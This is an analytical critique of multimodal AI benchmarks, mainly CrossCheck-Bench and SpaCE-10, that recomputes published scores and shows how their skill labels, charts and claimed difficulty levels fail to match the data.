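3. **Reasoning.** BrandIntent asks how the detected brand relates to the product. It may be the product's main brand, it may be present but irrelevant (for example, on something in the background), the product may be piggybacking on a brand that doesn't make it, or the detection may be a mistake. The answer is piggybacking.

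A model that treats every listing as honest would answer "Cetaphil", "yes" and "main brand". All three answers would be right for the original shampoo listing, but only the first is right for the charger. The benchmark is meant to expose this kind of failure.

A model that tends to flag listings but hasn't learned what Cetaphil sells could give the same wrong answers. The skill table would not help identify this cause, because it doesn't include brand knowledge. It lists spatial anchoring, character recognition and region-constrained OCR for BrandCategory, and adds attribute comparison and rule compliance for BrandIntent. A developer might try to improve the model's reading or its grasp of the rules when it was only missing a fact about the brand.

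### Labels against sample questions

Tian and colleagues print a sample question for each dataset, some of them abridged. A few of the skill labels fit very well. In LogoDiff, the model sees an authentic logo next to another one and must decide whether the brand is the same, which is clearly attribute comparison. In BrandCircumvention, the model is given a definition of the offence, hiding a name or logo so that buyers can't identify the brand, and must decide whether the product's seller is doing it, which fits the appendix's definition of rule compliance.

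ProductMainPart is a worse fit for spatial anchoring, though it is the only single-skill task for that skill. The mapping labels it "product main-part localisation", but the sample question is only whether the main product is clearly identifiable in the image, with two options. The model never has to point to the product or give its position. A model that always answered "clearly identifiable" would be right about every clear photograph. The sample also includes a description in Thai, so a model that can't read Thai has to guess what the main product is.

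Two other datasets with the spatial anchoring label also include positions, but as part of the question. ProductIntent supplies the coordinates of a box, and the video version of BrandIntent draws red boxes around the detected logos. Working out what lies inside a set of coordinates is also a spatial skill, so the label is defensible there. But finding the object is a different skill, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

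BrandRecognition is supposed to test only whether a model can read text in images. But in the Cetaphil sample, the title already contains the answer, so a model could get it right without looking at the image.

In StylePrice, the model has to choose the most reasonable price for a pair of Dunlop women's wellingtons from $7, $14, $28 and $56. The question gives both the brand and the product, so the picture adds little. That is fine for a test of price judgement, but StylePrice is an odd fit for the perception level, because answering mainly depends on knowing what wellingtons cost.

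The mismatch is greatest for BrandCategory. Its sample question gives the brand name, Educational Insights, as text, then asks the model to identify the category of the product in the picture, decide whether the brand sells such products, and answer yes or no. The mapping lists two reading skills for this dataset. Reading the packaging might help a model identify the product, but the model doesn't have to read the brand name from the image. The most important step is knowing what the brand sells, and none of the seven skills covers knowledge, although MM-Vet had a label for it.

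SKU has a value plausibility label, but its sample question is about whether two listings refer to the same product. Their titles might contain sizes or quantities that the model has to compare, but it can notice that two values differ without judging whether either is plausible.

### One code, two skills

The code A4 stands for cross-modal alignment (checking a picture against a text) in the appendix but for multi-frame reasoning (combining information from several frames of a video) in the main text.

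The mapping follows the main text. The four datasets marked A4 are exactly the four that use video. The appendix is not consistent with this. In one of its example prompts, labelled A4, the task is to judge whether a single picture of a red running shoe matches the title "Men's Leather Oxford Dress Shoes". Another example, called "cross-frame product match", is labelled A1 and A3, although ProductDiff, which has the same description in the mapping, is labelled only A4.

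So CrossCheck-Bench has no column for checking pictures against text, even though it is about contradictions between the two. BrandCategory and the single-image version of BrandIntent come close to testing this skill, but neither is marked for A4. Anyone who used the appendix's definition of A4 to interpret a model's low scores on the video datasets would conclude that the model was bad at matching pictures to text, when it might instead have trouble following a livestream.

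A2 also changes, from entity recognition in the main text to character recognition in the appendix. Entity recognition suits BrandCategory better, since the model has to recognise what the product is. But the main text's names don't justify the dataset's A6 mark, because A6 is called region-constrained OCR in both places.

The paper's chart of accuracy by skill also puts some scores under the wrong skills. The results for each dataset show that, for ten of the twelve models, the A1 column contains the BrandRecognition scores, A2 contains LogoDiff and A3 contains ProductMainPart. For the other two, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, A1 and A2 follow the mapping, but the datasets under A3 and A6 are swapped. As a result, the open model InternVL3-38B appears to score 92.4% at comparing attributes such as logos, although it scored 64.2% on LogoDiff.

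### How much the slips matter

Readers can easily work around the chart's mistakes because the paper also gives results by dataset. Those results still show how well a model spots a hidden logo or prices a pair of boots. A dataset's name and sample question are a better guide to what its score means than the skill code is.

Wrong marks in the skill table are a bigger problem for comparisons between datasets. BrandCategory matters most because Tian and colleagues use it as the starting point for three of their five added-skill comparisons. One compares it with ProductIntent, which adds only rule compliance according to the table. But BrandCategory depends on brand knowledge, while ProductIntent tests whether the model can tell if an item in the picture is for sale. A model that knows little about brands would do worse on BrandCategory, which would make applying rules look easier than it is.

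The doubtful A6 mark on BrandCategory also affects whether region-constrained OCR (A6) and rule compliance are separable, meaning that we can distinguish them from the results. BrandCategory is the only one of the nine composite tasks marked for region-constrained OCR but not rule compliance, so without that mark the two skills would have identical columns in the skill table across all nine. A model that failed every reasoning dataset could then be bad at reading text in a region or bad at applying rules, and only its score on ProductMainPartOCR, the single-skill task, would help to decide which.

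One sample question per dataset is limited evidence, and the full datasets may fit their labels better. Outsiders couldn't check this in June 2026, when the project page of Tian and colleagues still listed the data and code as forthcoming. The page also lists six kinds of conflict, including spatial conflicts and conflicts over instructions, that don't correspond to the fifteen datasets.

Some of the checks would be easy with access to the questions. Running BrandRecognition without the pictures would show how often the title reveals the answer, and asking a model in text what each brand sells would show how many BrandCategory errors are due to missing knowledge.

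## CrossCheck-Bench: what the scores show about the levels

Tian and colleagues tested thirteen models on the fifteen datasets. In their results for the separate datasets, integration is the easiest level for all thirteen models and reasoning is the hardest for most. This contradicts their conclusion that accuracy falls steadily from perception through integration to reasoning.

Nine of the models are open: three sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Ovis2, two of InternVL3, and Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B. The other four are OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ByteDance's own Seed 1.6. All received the same prompts, without worked examples. Seven expert annotators answered the questions under the same instructions.

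The next table gives each model's mean over the datasets in each level, recomputed from the published accuracies. Every dataset counts equally.

| Model | All datasets | Perception | Integration | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Seed 1.6 | 73.3 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.6 | 74.0 | 81.7 | 63.7 |
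| InternVL3-78B | 71.5 | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.7 | 69.3 | 78.7 | 62.9 |
| Ovis2-34B | 68.5 | 67.6 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 68.0 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.5 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 61.2 |
| Ovis2-16B | 67.2 | 68.9 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 65.3 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.0 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 59.3 |
| Ovis2-8B | 60.5 | 61.7 | 66.9 | 54.0 |
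| Mean of the models | 69.1 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 63.1 |
| Humans | 91.9 | 92.8 | 94.7 | 88.5 |

On average, the models score nearly eight points higher on integration than on perception, and humans also score higher on integration. Much of the models' gap comes from BrandCategory, an integration dataset on which they average 89.6%. Without it, ten of the thirteen models still score higher on integration. If StylePrice, the hardest perception dataset, is also excluded, the models average about 72% on both levels. Perception and integration may therefore be equally hard, but these scores give no evidence that perception is easier.

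The recalculated overall averages match the published ones in all but two rows. For humans, Tian and colleagues print 95.2 instead of 91.9. Weighting by the number of questions probably doesn't explain the difference, since they didn't weight the models' averages. With the correct figure, the human lead over GPT-4.1 falls from 18 points to 15. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they print 69.9 instead of 69.7. Three of its perception scores are identical to those of the 32B version, so someone may have copied them into the wrong row.

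### Where the reported decline comes from

The paper's text supports the decline with figures for three models, but most of these aren't scores for a whole level. GPT-4.1 is reported to drop from 85.3% on perception to 75.7% on reasoning. The first number is its score on one perception dataset, ProductMainPartOCR, and the second is its best score on any reasoning dataset, ProductIntent. For InternVL3-78B, the "perception" figure of 71.5% is its average over the whole benchmark, and the "reasoning" figure of 64.0% comes from the video version of BrandIntent. The decline for Qwen2.5-VL-72B also starts from its overall average, and it ends at 63.9%, which doesn't match any of the model's scores.

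From perception to reasoning, the scores actually fall by 7.3, 2.2 and 6.4 points, not the 9.6, 7.5 and 6.0 implied in the text. The three comparisons also leave out integration, the level where the scores stop declining steadily.

The same mix-up affects Tian and colleagues' claim that larger models gain on perception but much less reliably on the higher levels. They report that InternVL3 gained 3.5 points on perception from 38B to 78B, but that is the gain in its overall average. It gained 2.2 points on perception and 4.4 each on integration and reasoning. Ovis2 also gained more on integration (10.7) and reasoning (8.2) than on perception (5.9) from its smallest to its largest version. Only Qwen2.5-VL fits the claim, and only on reasoning, where it gained 3.6 points compared with 10.5 on perception.

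CrossCheck-Bench also reports that closed models lead open models by more on tasks that combine more skills. The lead is 7.8 points on perception, 7.8 on integration and 8.8 on reasoning.

### What makes a dataset hard

Answer format is an obvious suspect, because the datasets range from yes/no questions to written answers. But guessing doesn't explain why integration is easier. With the usual correction for guessing, GPT-4.1 succeeds on about 65% of perception questions, 80% of integration questions and 50% of reasoning questions, so the gaps grow. (This leaves out ProductDiff, whose answer format is unclear.)

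Human accuracy on the same questions is a much better guide to the models' accuracy than the number of skills the skill table lists for each dataset. Across the fifteen datasets, the correlation between human accuracy and the models' mean accuracy is 0.92. The correlation between the number of skills and the models' accuracy is only −0.25, which could easily be chance with fifteen datasets. Models do worst on StylePrice and the video version of BrandCircumvention, which are also two of the three hardest datasets for humans.

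Human errors also limit how much we can conclude from the models' errors. The experts scored 82.1% on the video version of BrandCircumvention, a yes/no question about whether a seller is hiding a brand. Either the experts misjudged many videos, or some official answers are wrong or debatable.

The two BrandCircumvention datasets account for much of the low reasoning average. On the video version, all nine open models scored between 49.9% and 53.9%, close to random guessing. On the version with still images, six open models from three families scored between 58.3% and 58.9%. Such a narrow range would make sense if about 58.6% of the questions had the same answer and these models nearly always gave it. In that case, it would be misleading to say the models failed to combine three skills, because they would not have engaged with the question at all. Without these two datasets, the models' average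 on reasoning would be 66.3%, less than three points below perception.

Tian and colleagues write that when a task needs all seven skills, top models often fail to exceed 50% and smaller ones stay below 40%. But no dataset needs all seven. The video version of BrandIntent needs the most, six, and ten of the thirteen models exceed 50% on it. The only score below 40% in the results is Ovis2-8B's 36.6% on StylePrice, which needs one skill.

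### The product rule fails in the wrong direction

If the skill labels were right, the single-skill scores should limit the composite ones. GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% on ProductMainPart, 89.9% on BrandRecognition and 85.3% on ProductMainPartOCR, the three datasets that test the skills listed for BrandCategory. Multiplying these accuracies and allowing for guessing on a yes/no question predicts a score of 80% on BrandCategory, but GPT-4.1 scored 98.1%. For SPU, which asks which of four products is the same as a given one, the same method predicts 65%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.4%.

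Those predictions are too high because ProductMainPart has two options, so lucky guesses inflate its score. Correcting each single-skill score for guessing lowers the predictions to 70% and 40%.

The expected score would be higher if the model's failures at different skills fell on the same questions, but it could not exceed the model's score on its weakest skill. The "upper limit" column below assumes that the failures overlap completely. Rule compliance has no single-skill task, so for the three reasoning datasets at the bottom the calculation assumes that GPT-4.1 is perfect at it.

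| Dataset | Chance level | Product rule | Upper limit | GPT-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPU | 25% | 40% | 52% | 90.4% |
| BrandCategory | 50% | 70% | 78% | 98.1% |
| SKU | 33% | 42% | 58% | 72.1% |
| BrandCircumvention | 50% | 73% | 78% | 67.8% |
| ProductIntent | 33% | 60% | 71% | 75.7% |
| BrandIntent | 25% | 36% | 52% | 74.7% |

GPT-4.1 beats the upper limit on five of the six datasets. Working backwards with the rule gives it a success rate at applying rules of 79% on BrandCircumvention, 156% on ProductIntent and 448% on BrandIntent, and a success rate can't exceed 100%. So either the composite tasks don't need all the skills in their rows, or the single-skill tasks test harder versions of those skills.

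Both are probably true. The sample questions suggest that a model can answer BrandCategory without reading anything in the picture. GPT-4.1 scored only 68.2% on LogoDiff, the single-skill task for attribute comparison, but picking out a matching product among four rarely depends on details as fine as a logo's. Humans also beat the predictions, scoring 97.8% on SPU against a predicted 87% and 99.5% on BrandCategory against a predicted 92%, so the pattern isn't specific to GPT-4.1.

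SPU also shows that single-skill scores can be poor predictors of composite scores. It is labeled with two skills, spatial anchoring and attribute comparison. InternVL3-38B had the best score on the spatial anchoring dataset (92.4%) but came second to last on SPU. Ovis2-8B had the best score on the attribute comparison dataset (77.9%) but came last on SPU. Across all thirteen models, SPU scores have slightly negative correlations with both spatial anchoring scores (−0.20) and attribute comparison scores (−0.28). Thirteen models are too few to conclude that the skills interfere with each other, but a developer couldn't use the single-skill scores to choose a model for product matching.

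### What an added skill costs

Tian and colleagues present five comparisons as a controlled test of what happens when a task needs more skills. The table below gives the reported change in the thirteen models' mean accuracy, that change recomputed from the paper's main results, and the change in human accuracy.

| Comparison | Added skills | Printed | Recomputed | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrandRecognition → video version | Multiple frames | −4.4 | −4.4 | −5.7 |
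| SPU → SKU | Value plausibility | −16.8 | −16.9 | −8.7 |
| BrandCategory → ProductIntent | Rule compliance | −15.8 | −21.2 | −6.7 |
| BrandCategory → BrandIntent | Attribute comparison, rule compliance | −23.6 | −18.2 | −5.2 |
| BrandCategory → BrandIntent (video) | Both of these and multiple frames | −30.6 | −30.6 | −11.5 |

Two of the printed figures are off by 5.4 points, in opposite directions, probably because some models' results for ProductIntent and BrandIntent were swapped in one place but not in the other. In the printed figures, a task that needs attribute comparison as well as rules is harder than one that needs only rules, but in the recomputed figures it is three points easier.

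Even with consistent figures, the paired tasks differ in much more than the added skill:

- **Video.** The sample question for BrandRecognition includes the listing's title, which names the brand. The sample for the video version has no title. Five models scored above 85% on still images and lost between 8 and 27 points on video, while the other eight gained two points on average. Losing the title could explain the fall as well as having to follow several frames could.
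- **Value plausibility.** SPU asks the model to choose one of four products. SKU gives it two listings and asks whether they are for the same product, with "insufficient information" as a third option. Two versions of one product, such as two sizes, count as a match for SPU but not for SKU, so the comparison also has to be finer.
- **Rule compliance.** BrandCategory is a yes/no question, while ProductIntent has three options and BrandIntent four. A model with the same underlying success rate would score about 3.5 points lower on ProductIntent and 5 points lower on BrandIntent, just because fewer guesses come out right.

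Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores show that the value plausibility comparison can be very misleading. The model scored 72.2% on StylePrice, the only dataset that tests this skill alone, which was the highest score of all thirteen models. Yet it also had the largest fall of any model from SPU to SKU, from 85.8% to 48.2%, which according to the labels would mean it is very poor at judging values. Perhaps it chose "insufficient information" too often; reading its answers would show whether it did.

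The effect of adding a skill also varies from one pair to the next. Moving to video lowers scores by 4.4 points on BrandRecognition, 7.9 on BrandCircumvention and 12.4 on BrandIntent. Some added skills even seem to help. ProductIntent has all the labels of BrandCircumvention plus character recognition, and its chance level is lower, yet the models score six points higher on it.

Video lowers human scores slightly more than model scores on BrandRecognition, so there is no sign there of a weakness specific to models. In the value plausibility and rule compliance comparisons, model scores drop two to three times as much as human scores. This suggests that the models have a real weakness somewhere in SKU and the reasoning datasets, though some of the difference arises because people start so close to 100%.

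### Conclusions that rest on the mislabelled chart

The paper's chart of accuracy by skill is mislabelled. None of the calculations so far uses it, but several statements in the paper's text depend on it, and most of them change once the scores are matched to the right skills.

On LogoDiff, the dataset intended for attribute comparison, GPT-4.1 beats InternVL3-38B by 68.2% to 64.2%. Tian and colleagues write that InternVL3-38B is better at this skill, but the chart compares scores from two different tasks. InternVL3-38B's 92.4% is for deciding whether the main product is identifiable, while GPT-4.1's 85.3% is for reading text on the product. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 75.1% on region-constrained OCR, behind GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, although Tian and colleagues credit it with the best result.

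Under the correct mapping, the chart also gives only limited support to the broader claim based on it, that models are good at the first three skills, which rely on perception, and struggle with the next three, which rely more on reasoning. In the first group, the models average 78.6% on spatial anchoring, 75.9% on character recognition and 68.3% on attribute comparison. In the second, they average 68.3% on multiple frames, 68.6% on region-constrained OCR and 54.5% on value plausibility, the only skill with a score well below the others.

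The scores give less support to the related claim that larger models improve steadily on the first group of skills but not on the second. Region-constrained OCR, from the second group, is the only one of the six skills that improves with every increase in size in all three open model families. Attribute comparison, from the first group, drops from 77.9% to 67.8% as Ovis2 gets larger.

### Does the diagnosis lead to a remedy?

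Tian and colleagues tried several ways to improve the three skills they considered weakest. They used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to explain its reasoning step by step, and Set-of-Mark prompting, which draws boxes around relevant parts of the image. They also fine-tuned models on 500 selected questions and designed their own two-round method, MM-CoT. In the first round, the model answers and gives its reasons. In the second, it receives the image again, with boxes around the things it mentioned, along with its earlier reasoning.

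| Method | Value plausibility | Region-constrained OCR | Rule compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 61.2 | 58.7 | 49.1 |
| Chain of thought | +0.8 | −2.4 | +1.7 |
| Set-of-Mark | +1.2 | +2.2 | −0.5 |
| Both in one prompt | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | +2.3 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| MM-CoT | +4.1 | +3.0 | +4.4 |

The second and third rows are the paper's best evidence that the skill labels are meaningful. Boxes help most with reading text in a region and don't help with rules, while step-by-step reasoning does the reverse, as expected if the labels are right. But the effects are only about two points and are reported without error bars. A score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the pattern could be partly luck.

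MM-CoT has the largest gains, but they are similar for all three skills, so they are weak evidence about which skill was missing. MM-CoT also gives the model a second attempt. Putting both kinds of help in a single prompt raised scores by a point at most, so much of the benefit may come from the second attempt. A fair comparison would let the model answer twice without any boxes.

The starting figures also don't match the main results. Accuracy on rule compliance is 49.1% without any intervention, but in the main results the thirteen models average at least 54.4% on every dataset with that label. The trials must have used a different mix of models or questions. Tian and colleagues report that MM-CoT gained 4.4 points for GPT-4o, which isn't one of the thirteen, and an average of 2.1 points for open models.

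None of the methods supplies the skill the model supposedly lacks. In their chart experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model the correct values and measured what it could do with them. The equivalent here would be to give the model the text on the product, or a list of what the brand sells, and count how many wrong answers become correct. That would be far better evidence of what causes an error than a small gain from a general prompt.

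### Corrections and newer models

Tian and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, but the abstract of the AAAI version still describes a "consistent performance drop" from perceptual matching to detecting contradictions. In June 2026, their project page had neither a correction nor results for newer models.

Other shopping benchmarks give some idea of how newer models compare, though on different questions. *OxyEcomBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested 20 models on 29 tasks from the Chinese retailer JD.com. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.1%. On checking whether a merchant's content matches the product, the models averaged only 20.8%, often because they missed small differences in colour or accessories and answered "consistent" by default.

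Experts sorted the OxyEcomBench tasks into four levels of difficulty, but these levels don't track accuracy closely either. Liu and colleagues report averages of 99.0% on understanding product highlights and 23.3% on answering shopping questions over several turns, though both tasks are in the second-hardest level.

Newer models seem to notice contradictions well when that is explicitly part of the task. For *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) took material from shopping livestreams on the Chinese platform Kuaishou, removed some of the evidence, and edited product texts to contradict the rest. Models had to answer a question about the product, or decline if the evidence was missing or conflicting. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had F1 scores between 93 and 97 for detecting conflicts, while the small open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 13. F1 penalises both missed conflicts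 and false alarms.

GPT-5.5 also chose the right answer 86.8% of the time, but it classified the state of the evidence correctly in only 38.5% of cases. This failure is less serious than it looks, because at least 1,289 of its 1,957 mistakes were on questions that the evidence did answer. On these, the model only had to say whether all the sources were present or some unneeded ones were missing. GPT-5.5 was evidently poor at making this distinction, but it declined to answer in 97% of the cases where it should have.

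## SpaCE-10: ten spatial skills that cannot all be told apart

SpaCE-10, a 2025 benchmark on how well models understand rooms, has no single-skill tasks, whereas CrossCheck-Bench has them for six of its seven skills. Each of SpaCE-10's eight tasks requires between five and eight of its ten atomic skills, so every skill score is an average over tasks that also test other skills. Because three of the skills appear in all eight tasks, each model gets the same score on all three.

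Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SpaCE-10*, wrote over 5,000 questions about 811 real indoor scenes, including kitchens, bathrooms and classrooms. The scenes come from four public collections of 3D scans. The ten skills are:

| Code | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Object recognition | Identify an object |
| C2 | Spatial localisation | Locate an object in space |
| C3 | Spatial relationship | Understand where objects are relative to each other |
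| C4 | Size comparison | Compare the sizes of objects |
| C5 | Counting | Count objects or areas |
| C6 | Function knowledge | Know what objects are for |
| C7 | Multi-view fusion | Combine information from several views |
| C8 | Forward thinking | Follow an instruction phrased positively |
| C9 | Reverse reasoning | Follow an instruction phrased in reverse, such as "which is not…" |
| C10 | Situated observation | Imagine looking at the scene from a given position |

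The skill table assigns them to the tasks as follows. (Gong and colleagues call the two counting tasks entity quantification and scene quantification.)

| Task | Typical question | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 | C8 | C9 | C10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | How many beds are there? | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Area counting | How many functional zones, such as a dining area, are there? | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
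| Size assessment | Which size comparison is correct? | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Object–object relations | Is the plant left or right of the TV? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Object–room relations | Where is the bed, seen from the entrance? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Entity presence | Which option lists only absent objects? | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Functional reasoning | What are the objects near the bed for? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
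| Spatial planning | Which plan for tidying the room is wrong? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The columns for object recognition, multi-view fusion and forward thinking have a tick in every row. The columns for spatial relationship and situated observation are also identical, with ticks in the same four rows. The ten skills therefore have only seven distinct columns, so they can produce only seven distinct scores.

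Suppose one model mistakes beds for sofas, and another recognises every bed but counts the same one twice when it appears in two pictures. The first has a problem with object recognition and the second with multi-view fusion. SpaCE-10 would give each model the same score for both skills. More questions of the same eight kinds wouldn't help, because the problem lies in the pattern of ticks. (Psychometricians have worked out formal conditions for when skills are separable.)

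Object–object and object–room relations also have identical rows in the skill table, with the same six labels. Yet LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, scored 64.5% on the first and 40.3% on the second, so the listed skills can't account for the 24-point gap.

### Ten skill scores for one model

Gong and colleagues report skill scores as averages that weight every task equally. The next table gives the task scores used in those averages, for questions with four options and one right answer. LLaVA-OneVision-72B had the highest total of the 25 models tested.

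| Task | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | Mean of 25 models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 44.1 | 32.3 | 80.3 |
| Area counting | 38.3 | 29.0 | 81.5 |
| Size assessment | 67.9 | 44.4 | 90.2 |
| Object–object relations | 64.5 | 45.5 | 80.2 |
| Object–room relations | 40.3 | 34.1 | 87.6 |
| Entity presence | 46.7 | 28.3 | 86.1 |
| Functional reasoning | 67.3 | 43.8 | 90.3 |
| Spatial planning | 36.2 | 28.8 | 86.3 |

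Averaging these scores by column gives the model's ten skill scores:

| Skills | Tasks averaged | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition, multi-view fusion, forward thinking | All eight | 50.7 | 85.3 |
| Spatial localisation | All except area counting | 52.4 | 85.9 |
| Spatial relationship, situated observation | Both relation tasks, functional reasoning, planning | 52.1 | 86.1 |
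| Function knowledge | Area counting, functional reasoning | 52.8 | 85.9 |
| Reverse reasoning | Entity presence, functional reasoning, planning | 50.1 | 87.6 |
| Size comparison | Size assessment | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Counting | Both counting tasks | 41.2 | 80.9 |

The mean of the ten skill scores is 52.1, which matches the published figure. Eight of the ten lie between 50 and 53, even though the task scores range from 36.2 to 67.9. Most skill scores are averages over several of the same tasks, so the differences between tasks largely cancel out.

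Spatial planning has too much influence on these averages. It has only 80 questions, about 2% of those with a single right answer, but it makes up a third of the reverse reasoning score and a quarter of the scores for spatial relationship and situated observation. With so few questions, a model's planning score has a standard error of about five points. GPT-4o got 19 of the 80 right, slightly fewer than expected from guessing.

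### Counting is weak, but it isn't the only weakness

The data support Gong and colleagues' best-known finding, that models are bad at counting. The 25 models average about 31% over the two counting tasks and none scores above 46%, while humans average 81%.

But counting stands out partly because it has its own column. The models did slightly worse on entity presence and spatial planning than on either counting task, and were further behind humans on those two tasks. Neither is reported as a separate skill. Both count toward the reverse reasoning score, an average that is raised by the models' much better results on functional reasoning.

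The counting score also combines two different tasks. GPT-4o had the highest counting score, 45.5, made up of 58.3% on objects and 32.8% on areas. Object counting was its joint best task, so a developer who saw only the skill score would underestimate how well it counts objects. InternVL2.5-1B, one of the smallest models tested, came third on counting because it scored 54.1% on areas, the best result of any model, despite scoring only 33.0% on objects. It may tend to choose a number that happens to be a common answer to the area questions, and checking its replies could confirm this.

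Gong and colleagues' skill table doesn't support their stronger claim that poor counting "greatly limits the compositional spatial capabilities" of current models. Six of the eight tasks have no tick for counting, so poor counting could limit only the other two, which consist of counting.

### Findings that come from the averaging

According to Gong and colleagues, size comparison is the skill most models have mastered best, and it is the highest skill score for 21 of the 25 models. But it is the only skill scored on a single task, size assessment, which is fairly easy, while the other skill scores mix easy tasks with hard ones. Size assessment is the best task for only five models, and tied for best for a sixth. A skill scored only on the object–object relations task would have a slightly higher average than size comparison.

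SpaCE-10 also reports that LLaVA-OneVision-72B leads on more than seven skills. It leads on only six in the task scores, and three of those are the same score under different names. InternVL2.5-78B leads on function knowledge, spatial relationship and situated observation, and GPT-4o leads on counting. The claim may hold among the models in the paper's main chart, but even there, the number of skills a model leads on depends on how many duplicate columns the benchmark includes.

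Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the skills are "not fully orthogonal", meaning they overlap. They take the similar pattern of scores across models as a sign that the models have a similar grasp of the different skills. But much of that similarity comes from how the scores are calculated. Even a model with very uneven abilities would get three identical scores, and a fourth that differs only because it leaves out one task.

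### The same tasks with fewer skills

SpaCE-10's comparison of basic and integrated questions gives better evidence about single skills. GPT-4o described each scene, and the team used its descriptions to generate most of a pool of over 10,000 basic questions. Two experts removed the bad ones, and the team then rewrote five of the task types to require more skills. Each comparison stays within one type of task, unlike the added-skill comparisons in CrossCheck-Bench.

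Gong and colleagues tested four small models on both versions: InternVL2.5 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion. The averages below are recomputed from the four models' scores. The paper prints 30.0 instead of 31.9 for object–room relations, and a fall of 42.9 points instead of 40.2 for functional reasoning. The last column gives how often the added skills would have to succeed under the product rule, with a chance level of 25%.

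| Task | Added skills | Basic | Integrated | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object–object relations | Multi-view fusion | 54.0 | 46.4 | 74% |
| Size assessment | Multi-view fusion | 57.3 | 38.2 | 41% |
| Object–room relations | Multi-view fusion | 51.0 | 31.9 | 26% |
| Functional reasoning | Multi-view fusion, reverse reasoning, situated observation | 83.0 | 42.8 | 31% |
| Entity presence | Multi-view fusion, reverse reasoning | 67.8 | 26.8 | 4% |

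Integrated questions are clearly harder. Entity presence falls almost to chance level. (Another version of the paper puts the integrated average at 31.3%, mainly because of a higher score for InternVL2.5-8B.)

But the added skills don't explain the falls very well. The first three tasks all add multi-view fusion, yet their implied success rates range from 26% to 74%. Functional reasoning adds the two skills that entity presence adds, plus a third, so its rate should be lower, but it is much higher whichever version of the entity presence score is used.

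The rewriting changed much more than the skills. A basic size question might ask how a crib compares with a wardrobe, while the integrated sample has four comparisons involving a door, a bed, a TV, a lamp and a plant. Making four comparisons is more work even if all five objects are visible in one picture and the model doesn't need to combine views.

Entity presence changed even more. The basic question asks which object is in the scene, while the integrated one asks which option contains *no* object from the scene. In one sample, each of the four options lists four objects. A model that judged each object correctly 90% of the time would get all sixteen right only about 19% of the time, though it could often find the answer despite a mistake or two. Every option in that sample includes a TV, described as brown, gray or black, so in a room with a TV the right answer depends on its colour,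 which isn't one of the ten skills.

Part of the fall in functional reasoning may come from removing a shortcut. Options in the basic version name an object and its function, so a model may be able to rule some out just by knowing what a wardrobe is for. Gong and colleagues left the objects' names out of the integrated version to prevent this. The basic score of 83.0% may therefore overstate what the models got from the pictures. The integrated options are also long and awkward. One says that among the objects near the bed there is one for storage, but none for cleaning the floor or providing ventilation.

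Errors in the questions may also explain some of the models' failures. Experts checked the basic questions before the team combined them, so a mistake they missed could spoil an integrated question that draws on several facts. But humans scored 86.1% on integrated entity presence and 90.3% on functional reasoning, so bad questions can't explain most of the failures. The models' weakness could be in reading negated questions, keeping track of many objects or combining views.

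*Spatial-IQ* (2026), a later benchmark of spatial skills, raises another problem with SpaCE-10, which reports basic and integrated results separately. Unlike Wang and colleagues' chart experiment, SpaCE-10 therefore doesn't show whether a model that answers an integrated question correctly can also answer the basic questions behind it.

Adding the five basic task types as rows could still improve the skill table by raising the number of distinct scores from seven to nine. Multi-view fusion would no longer have the same column as object recognition, because the basic questions don't require fusion. Basic functional reasoning needs spatial relationships but not situated observation, so those two skills would also get different scores. Only object recognition and forward thinking would still share a column.

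This assumes the labels are right, but Gong and colleagues label the tasks inconsistently. In the basic-versus-integrated comparison, they mark both relation tasks for reverse reasoning and no longer mark object–room relations for forward thinking. Those labels would give eight distinct scores for the original eight tasks.

A cleaner test of reverse reasoning would use the same lists of objects for two questions: which list contains only objects that are present, and which contains only objects that are absent. Each question would need its own correct list, but the number of objects and the length of the text could stay the same.

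### Questions with more than one right answer

SpaCE-10 also has 970 questions with several right answers, across the same five task types. They have the same skill labels as the single-answer versions, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much the format affects scores. The scores below are averages over the five task types, recomputed from the published results.

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers |
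|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 32.0 | 5.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.0 | 9.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 51.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 38.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.6 | 15.0 |
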